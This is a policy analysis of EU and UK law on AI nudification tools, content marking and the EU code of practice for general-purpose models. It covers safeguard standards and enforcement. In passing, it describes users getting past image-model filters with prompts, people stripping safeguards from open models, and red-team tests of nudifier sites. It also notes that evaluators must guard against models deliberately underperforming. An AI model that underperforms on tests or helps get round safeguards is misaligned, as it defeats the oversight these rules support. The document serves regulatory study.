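This defence is weak. Consent must come from the person depicted and be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. A checkbox records only a claim by the person who uploaded the photograph, who has a reason to lie. It doesn't collect the depicted person's consent or let the operator demonstrate it later. Even if an authority accepted the operator's account of the site's purpose, the site would fail the rest of the test, because non-consensual images are foreseeable, anyone can reproduce them, and nothing reliably prevents them.

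A serious check might require the depicted person to appear live on camera and agree to the particular image. Seck and Maier warned that identity checks carry privacy risks, especially for vulnerable groups such as sex workers. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence whom Soares interviewed, wanted whoever makes or shares an image to have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove its absence. The recital partly achieves this for the tools themselves by requiring demonstrable consent.

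The maximum fine may do little to deter such an operator. As Jarovsky explains, the ceiling for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the Act's two figures. A nudifier company with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most 7% of that, or €140,000. If the chance of enforcement were 10%, the expected fine would be €14,000, far less than the company would lose by giving up the business. An order to leave the market would be a more serious threat, if an authority could enforce it.

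**A hosted general image model with filters.** A frontier model provider whose chatbot edits photographs doesn't intend to produce the forbidden images. But it could hardly call them unforeseeable after the Grok scandal, and its filters are evidence that it foresaw them. If users can get past the filters with prompts alone, the case depends on whether the safeguards are good enough.

Markéta Gregorová, one of the MEPs who negotiated the law, told Soares that most AI providers already had such protections and complied. Her claim that they have protections is much safer than her claim that they comply. Köver (2026) gives OpenAI's and Google's prompt blocks as examples of existing safeguards in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, an explainer for the German site netzpolitik.org, but adds that people can get round them.

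If the best filters on the market still fail too often, a provider can match the state of the art but miss the recital's other condition. It could then argue that it can't be legally required to use a safeguard nobody has built. An authority could reply that providers have always had crude but dependable safeguards, such as refusing photographs of real people or disabling edits to bodies and clothing. Recital 12 lists "usage restrictions" among the possible measures. The answer probably depends on how much lawful use such a restriction would prevent, since the recital expressly leaves room for virtual clothes-fitting and medical applications.

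The quality of the provider's records may well matter as much as the quality of its filters. Its test results should come from the product it actually sells and cover known attacks. It also needs to record each complaint and what it did about it.

The developer of an open-weight model has little control over it after release, so the test depends heavily on how the model behaves as downloaded. If the unmodified model produces a realistic nude of a real person in response to a plain request, the developer has little defence. If the user must first retrain the model, the developer should be safe.

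Köver explains that responsibility then moves to anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, because that person counts as having made a new system. Article 5(1a) doesn't say this explicitly, but its limit on technical modification supports this reading. The AI Act still doesn't cover someone who alters a model at home and shares it with nobody.

A developer that publishes only weights could also argue that it has released a model, while the ban covers systems. Recital 12 mentions open-source release as a way to distribute a system, so the drafters clearly expected the ban to cover some open-source releases. A download that includes a ready-to-use interface is much easier to classify as a system than weights alone. A company that builds a nudifier website on someone else's open weights is the provider of that website and can't pass its responsibility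 back to the model's developer.

### The dispute over the open wording

Seck and Maier accepted that no safeguard can fully prevent such images and thought it sensible to exempt providers with effective ones. But they objected that providers would interpret effectiveness differently. They wanted the law to require each provider to explain in detail how its safeguards work and how effective it expects them to be, so that independent technologists could check the claims.

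The final text met this only in part. Recital 12 lists possible measures and includes the word "demonstrably", but nothing in Article 5(1a) requires a provider to publish its evidence. The AI Office can demand test results and examine them in private. A researcher outside the company can only attack the product and observe the results.

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, was more worried about excessive liability. Its April 2026 policy brief, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), argued that providers can't guarantee that nobody will circumvent their safeguards, since users constantly exchange new methods. It warned that making providers liable for any successful attack would in effect ban image generation. It proposed holding only providers without adequate safeguards liable, and sparing systems whose safeguards people can bypass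 only "with considerable effort".

They were particularly concerned about open-source developers, who can't control what others do with their work. Köver reports that AlgorithmWatch feared heavy liability would paralyse free research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it.

The legislature adopted most of this reasoning, but the test in Article 5(1a) is whether a bypass involves technical modification, whereas AlgorithmWatch's test was how much effort it takes. A user who spends two days inventing an elaborate series of prompts puts in considerable effort without modifying anything. Under AlgorithmWatch's test, the provider would probably have fallen outside the ban. Under Article 5(1a), it does so only if the output isn't reproducible or the safeguards were adequate. Once the user posts the prompts online, the next person can bypass the safeguards in two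 minutes, and both tests give the same result.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch wanted safeguards to be as strict as possible, with regular testing and a way for users to report weaknesses. They also wanted apps to obtain consent before editing any image of a real person, except for art and satire. The final article covers only intimate and sexual material.

The case for flexible wording is that precise rules go out of date and that the products vary. The same article covers a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, a face-swapping app and a downloadable video model, and a list of compulsory filters would suit at most one of them. The products also differ in how many lawful images a filter can acceptably block.

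This is a good argument against putting a fixed list of filters in the statute, but it is much weaker against requiring a common way to measure results. The Commission could let providers choose their safeguards and still tell them whether to count failures per attempt or per user, which attacks to include, and how soon to repeat the tests after changing a model. Without such instructions, both cautious and careless providers have to guess how to measure their results.

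Michael McNamara, one of the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on the bill, told Euronews (2026) in May that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty until now". The new law makes the legal position of nudifiers clearer. Providers of general image generators with decent but imperfect filters now know which law applies, but not how good their filters must be.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

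The draft guidelines are the European Commission's first chance to reduce that uncertainty. According to its press release of 2 December, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, they explain how the bans apply and supplement its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices. The Commission acknowledges that the existing guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

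The amending law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, which gave companies a little over four months to prepare. The Commission released its draft on the last day of that period, too late for providers that had already redesigned their filters to use it. Comments remain open for 37 days, so a final version that takes account of them all cannot appear before 8 January. Until the final version appears, providers that follow the draft risk the Commission changing it.

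An authority can open a case before the guidelines are final. It would probably start with an easy one, such as a nudifier whose only safeguard is a checkbox, because that would not be "adequate" on any plausible reading. A case against a general image model would be much riskier without an agreed reading of "reliably prevent".

To be useful to frontier model providers, the final guidelines would have to specify at least how often an output must recur to count as reproducible, whether installing someone else's add-on is a significant technical modification, and what evidence makes a reduction "demonstrable". A longer list of possible safeguards would help far less, since the large providers already use most of the measures in recital 12.

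Providers can use the consultation to argue that their current practices should be the benchmark. They know the most about what is feasible, but Edelman's work on employment law is a reason to check whether those practices prevent sexual deepfakes. Victims' groups and independent testers can submit evidence of failures by the same deadline.

### The first days of enforcement

Nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, an article written with Benjamin Shultz for Indicator. The article also reported a test of what such sites do. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that the ten sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total.

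The two journalists tested ten sites by uploading a photorealistic image of a person who doesn't exist. They used an artificial image to avoid undressing a real person without consent.

| Result of the upload | Sites out of ten |
|---|---|
| Rejected the image because of its content | 0 |
| Began undressing the person without payment | 8 |
| Showed a nude result for free | 6 |

The sites did not produce forbidden material in this test, because a nude picture of an invented person is not an image of an identifiable person. In theory, a site could allow artificial faces and block photographs of real people, so Mantzarlis concluded only that it was unclear whether the sites could prevent non-consensual images. The main safeguards appeared to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings.

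The result is more damaging than that cautious conclusion suggests. A person who doesn't exist can't consent, so a working consent check should have stopped the upload, yet six sites delivered a nude. Those sites had no dependable way to collect consent, unless they had recognized the face as artificial, which seems unlikely for services that rely on checkboxes. The four sites that showed no free result did not necessarily have better safeguards, since none of them rejected the image because of its content and some may have required payment first.

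Mantzarlis proposed two ways to get firmer evidence. Regulators could obtain full access to how nudifiers process uploaded images, or the law could protect testers who use real photographs that volunteers have donated for the purpose.

The second idea addresses a difficulty in the law. For child abuse material, recital 13 gives red-teaming as an example of legitimate use. The amending law has no equivalent passage for intimate images of adults, so a researcher who tested a site by uploading a stranger's photograph might commit the act the ban forbids. Using a photograph of a volunteer who gives explicit consent would largely solve this, because the resulting image would be lawful. The test would still show whether the site checks for consent, provided the volunteer gave consent only to the researcher.

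NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) gave the same count of nine sites out of ten on 3 December, based on research that Green MEPs commissioned from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. Shultz also writes for Agora and the traffic figures match, so this is probably the same investigation, not independent confirmation. The only site that seemed to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law.

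The European Commission's own first step targeted the companies that help people find nudifiers. On 2 December it asked Meta, Apple's App Store, and Google's app store and search engine whether they had properly assessed the risk of spreading such apps, and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal ones. The Commission made these requests under the DSA, so they concern how the platforms deal with other companies' tools, and the answers won't show what it considers an adequate safeguard under Article 5(1a).

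Pressure on intermediaries could still work faster than cases against the sites. Mantzarlis found that the sites relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google to operate, and that Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. At least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, so capable models are likely to remain available.

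Some intermediaries escape the ban. For *Targeted and Ignored*, an October 2026 study, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They found 22 on "gateway" sites, which place a link to a nudifier beside a named person's biography or portrait. Gateway sites generate nothing themselves, so they are hard to describe as providers or deployers of an AI system. Shultz and colleagues wanted the new rules to cover these sites and proposed due-diligence duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars.

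Many member states were also late in designating the authorities that supervise AI systems, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. In the spring of 2026, the European Commission's public list of national contact points, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, had entries for eight of the 27 countries, and three of those designations were still pending. On 17 June, a tracker on artificialintelligenceact.eu classed the status of designations as clear in nine countries, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six.

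A designated authority may also lack legal powers. Berdaï told Soares in June that Luxembourg's regulator had the skills to enforce the AI Act but could not do so until the national parliament passed a law. Berdaï named Italy and Denmark as among the few countries that had passed such a law. Lithuania's regulator said that the division of work with the AI Office was not yet fully defined.

The position improved somewhat before December. Germany's Federal Network Agency took on the role in the summer and, Köver reports, received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. Ireland opened an AI Office about five months before the ban began. Individuals and organisations can also complain to the authorities or go to court.

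The delays matter most for cases against small nudifiers, which usually fall to national authorities because the operators use other companies' models. Frontier model providers can't count on the same delay, since the AI Office supervises most of their products directly and already has a complaint tool for them. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system that only the Office supervises, the Office has four months to either announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. A request made on the first day of the ban would require an answer by early April 2027.

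## Guidance and codes written by regulators

The European Commission's draft guidelines on sexual deepfakes are at an early stage, but the Commission has already completed guidelines on other parts of the AI Act. These cover the original bans in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50, which include marking AI-generated content. Most of the large AI companies have also signed a code of practice on marking.

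### How the Commission makes guidelines

The AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on both articles. It published a draft of the Article 50 guidelines on 8 May 2026 and took comments until 3 June, according to the law firm Covington (2026). It also consulted the member states through the AI Board, where their representatives meet. It approved the final text on 20 July.

The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) provided that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, a later step that had to wait for the translations. Article 50 itself began to apply on 2 August. The translations were available by 5 November, when the Commission last updated its page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

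Similarly, the Commission approved the older guidelines, the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), on 4 February 2025, two days after the first bans in Article 5 began to apply. The formal version is dated 29 July 2025, almost six months after the bans began.

Companies design their products well before a law applies, so guidance published the week the law starts to apply mostly helps them correct finished products. The marking duty was an exception because the legislature gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply, more than four months after the final text appeared.

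The Commission can revise guidelines without a vote in Parliament. It has promised to review the Article 50 guidelines "as soon as necessary", taking account of technology, enforcement experience and court rulings, and it may amend or withdraw them. But it set no date for the review, so an outdated passage can remain in place until the Commission decides to change it.

### Why providers follow guidelines that do not bind them

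Only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a court can rule against a provider that copied an approved example or in favor of one that ignored the guidelines.

But most disputes never reach a court. Officials judge a provider's safeguards first, and they need a common reading of the law. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expected the Article 50 guidelines to be the primary reference document for national authorities. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that prepared the draft guidelines, itself supervises most of the products of frontier model providers.

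A provider that departs from the guidelines has to persuade the office that wrote them, or pay for an appeal. Following the guidelines is a good practical defence, since the Commission would find it awkward to fine a company for doing what its own guidelines recommend. A court hearing a claim from a victim or a competitor would have less reason to be lenient to the provider.

### Safeguards in the 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices

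Several of the original bans already depended on safeguards, although none used the words "reasonable and adequate". One prohibits systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It does not cover systems that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The same software could therefore be legal for one police force and illegal for another whose officers made no such assessment.

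The ban on manipulative AI applies only if a system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so the guidelines exclude manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause such harm from the ban. A safeguard that makes significant harm unlikely should therefore take a system outside the ban, even though the ban doesn't mention safeguards.

Safeguards matter most for police use of live facial recognition and similar technology in public places. The Act generally prohibits this use, except to find victims of certain crimes and missing people, prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, or locate suspects. The European Commission's guidelines include a chapter on the safeguards and conditions for these exceptions. Police must assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system, and get prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. They must also notify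 the supervisory authorities of each use.

An inspector can check most of the requirements in the facial recognition chapter from documents, for example by confirming that an authorisation exists. An image filter is harder to assess because it can run on every request and still let too many forbidden pictures through. The chapter is therefore a poor model for Article 5(1a), where disputes will usually be about how well a safeguard works. The Commission also described the examples in its 2025 guidelines as "merely indicative" and called for an assessment of each case.

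### What "technically feasible" means for marking

Article 50(2) is closer to the deepfake ban because it also concerns how well a technical measure performs. It requires marking to have four qualities as far as technically feasible.

In its final guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explained each of them:

- An effective solution detects its own marks and lets people distinguish the provider's AI-generated content from other content.
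- A reliable solution does this accurately under normal conditions, across the variety of content that the system produces.
- A robust solution remains accurate after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- An interoperable solution works across different companies' systems.

The Commission did not set a minimum score for any of the properties it defined. Suppose a detector recognises 98% of a provider's unaltered images, 90% of its cropped images and 40% of the images from which someone has tried to remove the mark. The first figure measures reliability and the other two measure robustness, but the definitions don't settle whether 40% is enough. They do make it harder for a provider to cite the 98% figure as evidence that its product is robust.

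A solution is technically feasible if a provider could implement it in the specific system with currently available technology. Providers do not have to use a technique that nobody has finished developing or put on the market. The Commission calls feasibility an "objective notion" that does not depend on a provider's resources. Covington inferred from the same wording in the draft that small providers could not call a measure infeasible merely because it was expensive for them.

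Cost still matters, because Article 50(2) lists it separately. The guidelines allow for cases in which a technique costs too much for the small improvement it brings. A start-up therefore can't rely on having only three engineers, but it can argue, as Google could, that an expensive second watermark would hardly help anyone recognise its output.

The solution must also match the state of the art, which the Commission defines as a developed stage of technical capability that people in the field accept as good practice. This definition excludes experimental research. The final guidelines add a sentence, missing from the draft, that requires providers to keep adapting their solutions as the state of the art develops.

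Applying this reading of feasibility to sexual deepfakes would be risky. A provider that has done everything technically feasible complies with Article 50(2) even if skilled users can still remove its marks, but Article 5(1a) does not limit its requirements to what is technically feasible.

The guidelines also create new safety-measure exemptions. A system built into a physical product, such as a car's navigation system, may use weaker marking if "effective technical measures" prevent its output from leaving the product. Strictly technical output for a limited group of professionals needs no marking if it stays inside the company and "appropriate safeguards" prevent foreseeable misuse. The Commission gives isolated cloud storage and access controls as examples of such safeguards, but does not explain how strong they must be or define "effective" or "appropriate".

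### Assistive editing before and after the consultation

Article 50(2) exempts systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. Most people would agree that correcting a spelling mistake is standard editing and replacing somebody's face is not. The Commission had to classify the edits in between, and it changed several classifications after the consultation.

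The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, published in May, and the final text from July give these answers:

| Edit | May 2026 draft | July 2026 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | Exempt | Exempt |
| Translating a text | Must be marked | Exempt |
| Turning a black-and-white picture into colour | Must be marked | Exempt |
| Blurring or pixelating faces | Must be marked | Exempt |
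| Deleting or obscuring a background | Must be marked | Exempt |
| Extreme changes to light or colour | Must be marked | Must be marked if they change the meaning, intent and message |
| Summarising a text | Must be marked | Must be marked |
| Altering a person's body shape or skin colour | Must be marked | Must be marked |

In both versions, an edit no longer counts as standard editing if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The Commission kept the wording of this general definition but reversed its answer on four common kinds of edit. A company that had read only the definition could not have predicted either list with much confidence, so most of the practical content is in the examples.

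Some of the new answers are easy to defend. A faithful translation keeps the meaning of the original, and blurring a face usually protects someone's privacy. Marking all such material would also make the mark less informative, because it would appear on much work that people had written or photographed themselves.

The exemption for backgrounds is harder to apply. Suppose a news photograph shows a politician speaking to an almost empty square, and an editor uses AI to remove the square. The final list exempts deleting a background, but requires marking when removing objects or people changes the meaning. This edit fits the marking requirement better, because it hides how few people came. A provider's software can't easily distinguish it from deleting the background of a holiday portrait.

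The exemption applies to each output separately. If a chatbot translates one report and summarises another, the provider needs to mark only the summary. The provider could build a classifier to distinguish the two tasks, but would then be responsible for the classifier's mistakes. Marking everything is often simpler, and the exemption does not prohibit it.

The consultation produced stricter rules as well as concessions. In the draft, games and virtual reality could go without marks if users knew that the content was artificial and nobody recorded it. The final text exempts them only if marking is also technically infeasible. The draft let providers use their own detection tools as long as these were interoperable. Now they must use publicly available, industry-standard tools where those exist, and may rely on their own only until suitable standards appear.

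The Commission also tightened its definition of robustness. In May, it defined a robust solution as one that maintained its "intended performance levels" under difficult conditions. A provider that intended its watermark to survive only light cropping could have argued that the watermark met this definition. The July definition requires accurate identification after both ordinary alterations and attacks, whatever the provider intended.

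### The code of practice on marking

The Commission left many of the engineering details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with contributions from AI companies, academics and other groups. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) reports two drafts, in December 2025 and March 2026, before the final version on 10 June. The Commission and the AI Board then assessed the code as adequate. The law firm Morais Leitão dates their assessments to 8 and 9 July.

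The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) uses "will" for measures that signatories must take and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. A compliance officer can therefore use the code to list everything an authority is going to check.

Signatories generally have to mark images, audio, video and text in two ways when the file can carry extra data. They must attach digitally signed metadata, which is information that records the content's artificial origin and reveals tampering, and embed an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. Metadata is easily lost when someone takes a screenshot, but a watermark is harder to remove from the picture.

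Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. That is roughly 150 English words, so a chatbot's two-sentence answer needs no watermark.

The 200-token threshold is the closest the marking rules come to the numerical limits in SB 53. Two inspectors who count tokens the same way would agree on whether a text exceeds it. But the threshold determines only which texts need a watermark, not how often a provider's detector must find it. The code acknowledges that detection may be less reliable for shorter texts and, to compensate, lets providers restrict the text detector to verified expert users. Most people who receive an AI-written letter may therefore be unable to check it for a watermark themselves.

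A signatory may later replace the two layers with another technique, even a single one, if it proves to the authorities that the technique performs at least as well. This lets the code accommodate new techniques without an amendment. The proof should use recognised benchmarks. Until these exist, the signatory that wants to change its safeguard may also design the test, which it must document and the authorities can review.

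In the May draft of the guidelines, the European Commission also maintained that no single technique met all four requirements and that providers had to combine several. The final guidelines drop this passage from their discussion of the state of the art and leave the two-layer requirement to the code. A provider that hasn't signed the code can now argue more easily that one very good watermark is enough.

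The European Commission expects companies that have not signed the code to explain in detail how their measures comply, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the code. These companies may also receive more requests for information and access to their systems. For signatories, the authorities will focus on whether they comply with the code, and may reduce a fine if they do. A signatory that opts out of part of the code loses these advantages for that part.

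The Commission could also have adopted common rules binding every provider if it had found the code inadequate. This gave companies a reason to help produce an acceptable voluntary code, even if they disliked some of its measures.

These incentives seem to have worked. The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 by 18 November, including companies that only use AI systems. The section for providers had 103 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, was not on the list. The law does not require xAI to sign, but xAI would have to show by other means that its marking complies.

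Wide adoption doesn't prove that the code is demanding. Slaughter and May point out that the first draft would have imposed firm duties on model suppliers, whereas the final version only encourages them to build in watermarks. The change has a sound legal reason, since Article 50 applies to systems, but it leaves a gap for open-weight models. A developer that publishes only weights can omit the watermark, and each company that builds a product on those weights must then add its own.

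Companies could also decide to do no more than the code requires. If an authority checks signatories only against the code, a company gains no further legal benefit from adding a third layer of marking. The duty to keep up with the state of the art partly solves this problem, if authorities enforce it against signatories too.

Signing the code doesn't remove all legal risk either. The Commission describes it as a "legally certain" way to demonstrate compliance, while Slaughter and May warn that following it does not guarantee compliance. These statements are easier to reconcile given that a signatory can be fairly sure how the authorities will approach its case, but the Court of Justice could still decide that Article 50(2) requires more.

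No equivalent code covers sexual deepfakes. The Commission will therefore have to include any such detail in its guidelines or leave providers to find it in technical standards and one another's practices.

### The British defence of "all reasonable steps"

The United Kingdom has used criminal law against the same tools, with a stricter form of exemption. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* created an offence of making, adapting, supplying or offering a "generator of purported intimate images". The offence came into force on 29 June 2026 and carries a maximum penalty of three years in prison. Directors and managers can be personally liable if a company commits the offence with their consent or connivance.

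A defendant has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without consent. In Britain the defendant must therefore prove that its safeguards were good enough, whereas the structure of the EU ban in Article 5(1a) suggests that the authority must prove they were not. "All reasonable steps" also seems more demanding than the EU's "reasonable and adequate" measures. A company that had a good prompt filter but never checked its output would have trouble showing that it had taken every reasonable step.

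An intimate-image generator for consenting adults is lawful in principle in the EU. The British offence covers generators of intimate images in general, and consent appears only in the defence, so the maker of such a tool would need to prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent other uses.

General image models have some protection before the defence is even considered. The offence applies only if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the defendant had made or supplied the thing for use as an intimate-image generator. A website that advertises digital undressing plainly meets this test. A general chatbot with working filters probably does not, but one widely used for this purpose with its provider's knowledge would be a closer case. Safeguards could then matter both as part of the circumstances and as the defence.

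The Act sets more precise conditions for internet companies that merely store such a tool for a user. They commit no offence if they did not know what it was and promptly removed it or disabled access once they found out. These conditions are fairly clear, although "promptly" leaves some room for argument.

On 15 October 2026, three and a half months after the offence took effect, the Home Office issued non-statutory guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). It covers the sections that set out the offence, the "all reasonable steps" defence, the further defences and the rules for internet companies. The Home Office suggests that other criminal justice agencies and victims' organisations may also find it useful.

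Police guidance can influence which companies officers investigate and what evidence they collect. It has less influence over the final meaning of "all reasonable steps", because a criminal court has to apply the statute to the evidence. An AI company also can't ask the police to approve its filter in advance. It has to keep records of which steps it considered, which it took and why it rejected the rest, because it may need them to prove its defence.

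## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Providers of the most capable AI models have more detailed official guidance than providers of image generators have under the deepfake ban. Their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act are just as open-ended, but since July 2025 they have been able to sign a code of practice with a 40-page chapter on safety and security. The code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for providers of all general-purpose models.

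### What a signature gives a provider

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to mitigate systemic risks, protect its model from theft, evaluate the model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", including by attacking it, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The article sets no numerical standard for any of these duties. For example, a provider that discovers its model can help amateurs grow a dangerous virus must reduce that risk, but the article doesn't specify by how much.

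Under the EU AI Act's *Article 56*, the AI Office organises the drafting of codes that fill in such details, and the Commission publishes an assessment of whether each code is adequate. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that this code is adequate. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, while other providers must justify their own measures and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. The arrangement for the later marking code is much the same.

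According to the code itself, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. But the Commission suggests that even companies that reject the code compare their own measures with it.

Until July 2026, the Commission could also have formally approved a code and given it "general validity" throughout the EU. The EU's amending law removed that power. The Commission can still impose common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, but otherwise a code doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed it.

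### How the drafts changed

In November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments objected to putting "un-tested norms" on the most capable AI models and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Apparently because of this proposal, negotiators for Parliament and the Council added codes of practice to the AI Act in the closed final talks, although neither institution had asked for them.

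The Commission then appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Three working groups wrote the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio the group on technical safeguards, and the former MEP Marietje Schaake the group on governance. Markus Anderljung, a co-author of *From Principles to Rules*, was one of Schaake's vice-chairs. The code fits that paper's advice to start with principles and add rules as practice matures.

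Participants commented on successive drafts. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters collected feedback through channels including a survey and workshops for providers, which gave companies their own meetings with the people writing their obligations. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but did not say which changes companies or civil society groups had obtained.

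Three changes show that the drafting didn't move in a single direction:

- **Performance indicators.** The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained key performance indicators alongside its commitments and measures. The third draft dropped them, and the final text has none, although Article 56 mentions them "as appropriate". This made the code harder to check.
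- **Protection against theft.** The third draft asked signatories to reach at least a named security level from a report by the research organisation RAND. The final text lets each provider set its own goal, but the goal must cover an attacker much like the one RAND had in mind for that level. The wording is looser, but the minimum is nearly the same.
- **Protection of staff who report risks.** In the third draft, a promise not to retaliate against them was a separate commitment. In the final text it is the last of seven examples of a "healthy risk culture", which is clearly weaker, though EU whistleblower law still applies.

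The third draft had 16 safety commitments and the final text has ten, partly because the drafters merged some. They published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the date set in Article 56.

### From a list of risks to a decision to release

The final text is *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). A signatory first writes a framework for managing systemic risks. It must then complete a full assessment at least once before releasing a model.

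**Identifying risks.** Every signatory must assess four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also look for others, using a list of examples that includes non-consensual intimate images. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker models can produce sexual deepfakes, so a provider can easily argue for leaving them out.

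To analyse a risk, the provider tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate".

**Setting acceptance criteria.** For each of the four compulsory risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The provider must then justify how it uses the tiers to decide which risks are acceptable.

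The provider must also apply a safety margin to account for weak tests, later improvements in the model and people getting round its safeguards. For example, a company might decide that a model scoring 50% on a test of virology skills is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. If its new model scores 44%, it passes with a margin of five points, which puts the limit at 45%, but fails with a margin of ten. The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but lets the company choose both the 50% threshold and the size of the margin.

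If the provider finds the risks unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced them. The rule is strict, but the provider itself decides what level of risk is unacceptable.

**Evaluating the model.** Under the code, testers must try as hard to elicit dangerous abilities as the criminals in the provider's own risk scenarios would, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They must also have enough time to test, with at least 20 business days listed as suitable for most risks. Providers must normally use independent external evaluators as well.

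**Choosing safeguards.** The code requires safeguards to be "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how the provider releases the model. Its examples include filtering training data, screening prompts and limiting access to vetted users. The code sets no maximum bypass rate, so the provider still has to decide how many successful attacks are too many. Unlike under the deepfake ban, the provider must explain this decision to the AI Office in writing.

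The provider must set a security goal for protecting the model's weights that covers attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. An appendix lists measures such as encryption with at least 256-bit security and a review every six months of who has access. A provider may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

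**Reporting.** By the time it releases a model, the provider must give the AI Office a report justifying the decision. A provider that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may send an interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The report must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for the provider to show only flattering ones.

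| Step | What the code fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Four compulsory risks | Which other risks are systemic |
| Accepting risks | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how wide the margin is |
| Evaluation | Internal tests and, normally, external ones | Which tests are "appropriate" |
| Safeguards | Testing under attack | How often a safeguard may fail |
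| Security | Minimum attacker and a list of measures | Equivalent measures |
| Updating reports | Every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions | Whether other changes are "material" |
| Reporting incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days | Whether a model probably contributed |

The deadlines for reporting incidents are the clearest rules in the code. A provider has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

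The code uses "appropriate" dozens of times, and its glossary partly defines the word. It means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Under one of the code's opening principles, providers will often need at least the state of the art.

The code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. This is stricter than the Commission's guidelines on marking, where accepted good practice is enough. A company therefore can't defend weak safeguards merely by showing that its competitors use them too. But officials still have to establish what the forefront is, and most of the people who know work for the providers.

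The European Commission has begun to explain the code's individual commitments. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a Commission report published in October 2026, analyses Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and offers recommended priorities and a detailed checklist. Commitment 8 already included an unusually precise presumption that a provider has defined responsibilities clearly if it assigns them in a specified way. For example, the executive who monitors risk can't also run research or product development. An inspector could check this separation from an organisation chart, but not whether the executive has any influence.

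*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, described the code as a powerful incentive towards "measurably safer practices". That is fair for the rules on security, testing and reporting. It fits the rules on acceptable risk less well, because two signatories can measure the same danger and reach opposite decisions while both comply with the code.

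### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

The code sets fewer requirements for a model that is no more dangerous than one the provider has already assessed. Without this exemption, a provider would have to hire external evaluators for every smaller or cheaper version of an existing model.

The older model is the "safe reference model". It must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. The provider also needs detailed knowledge of it and must have no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. Many older models can therefore serve as references even though nobody assessed them under the code.

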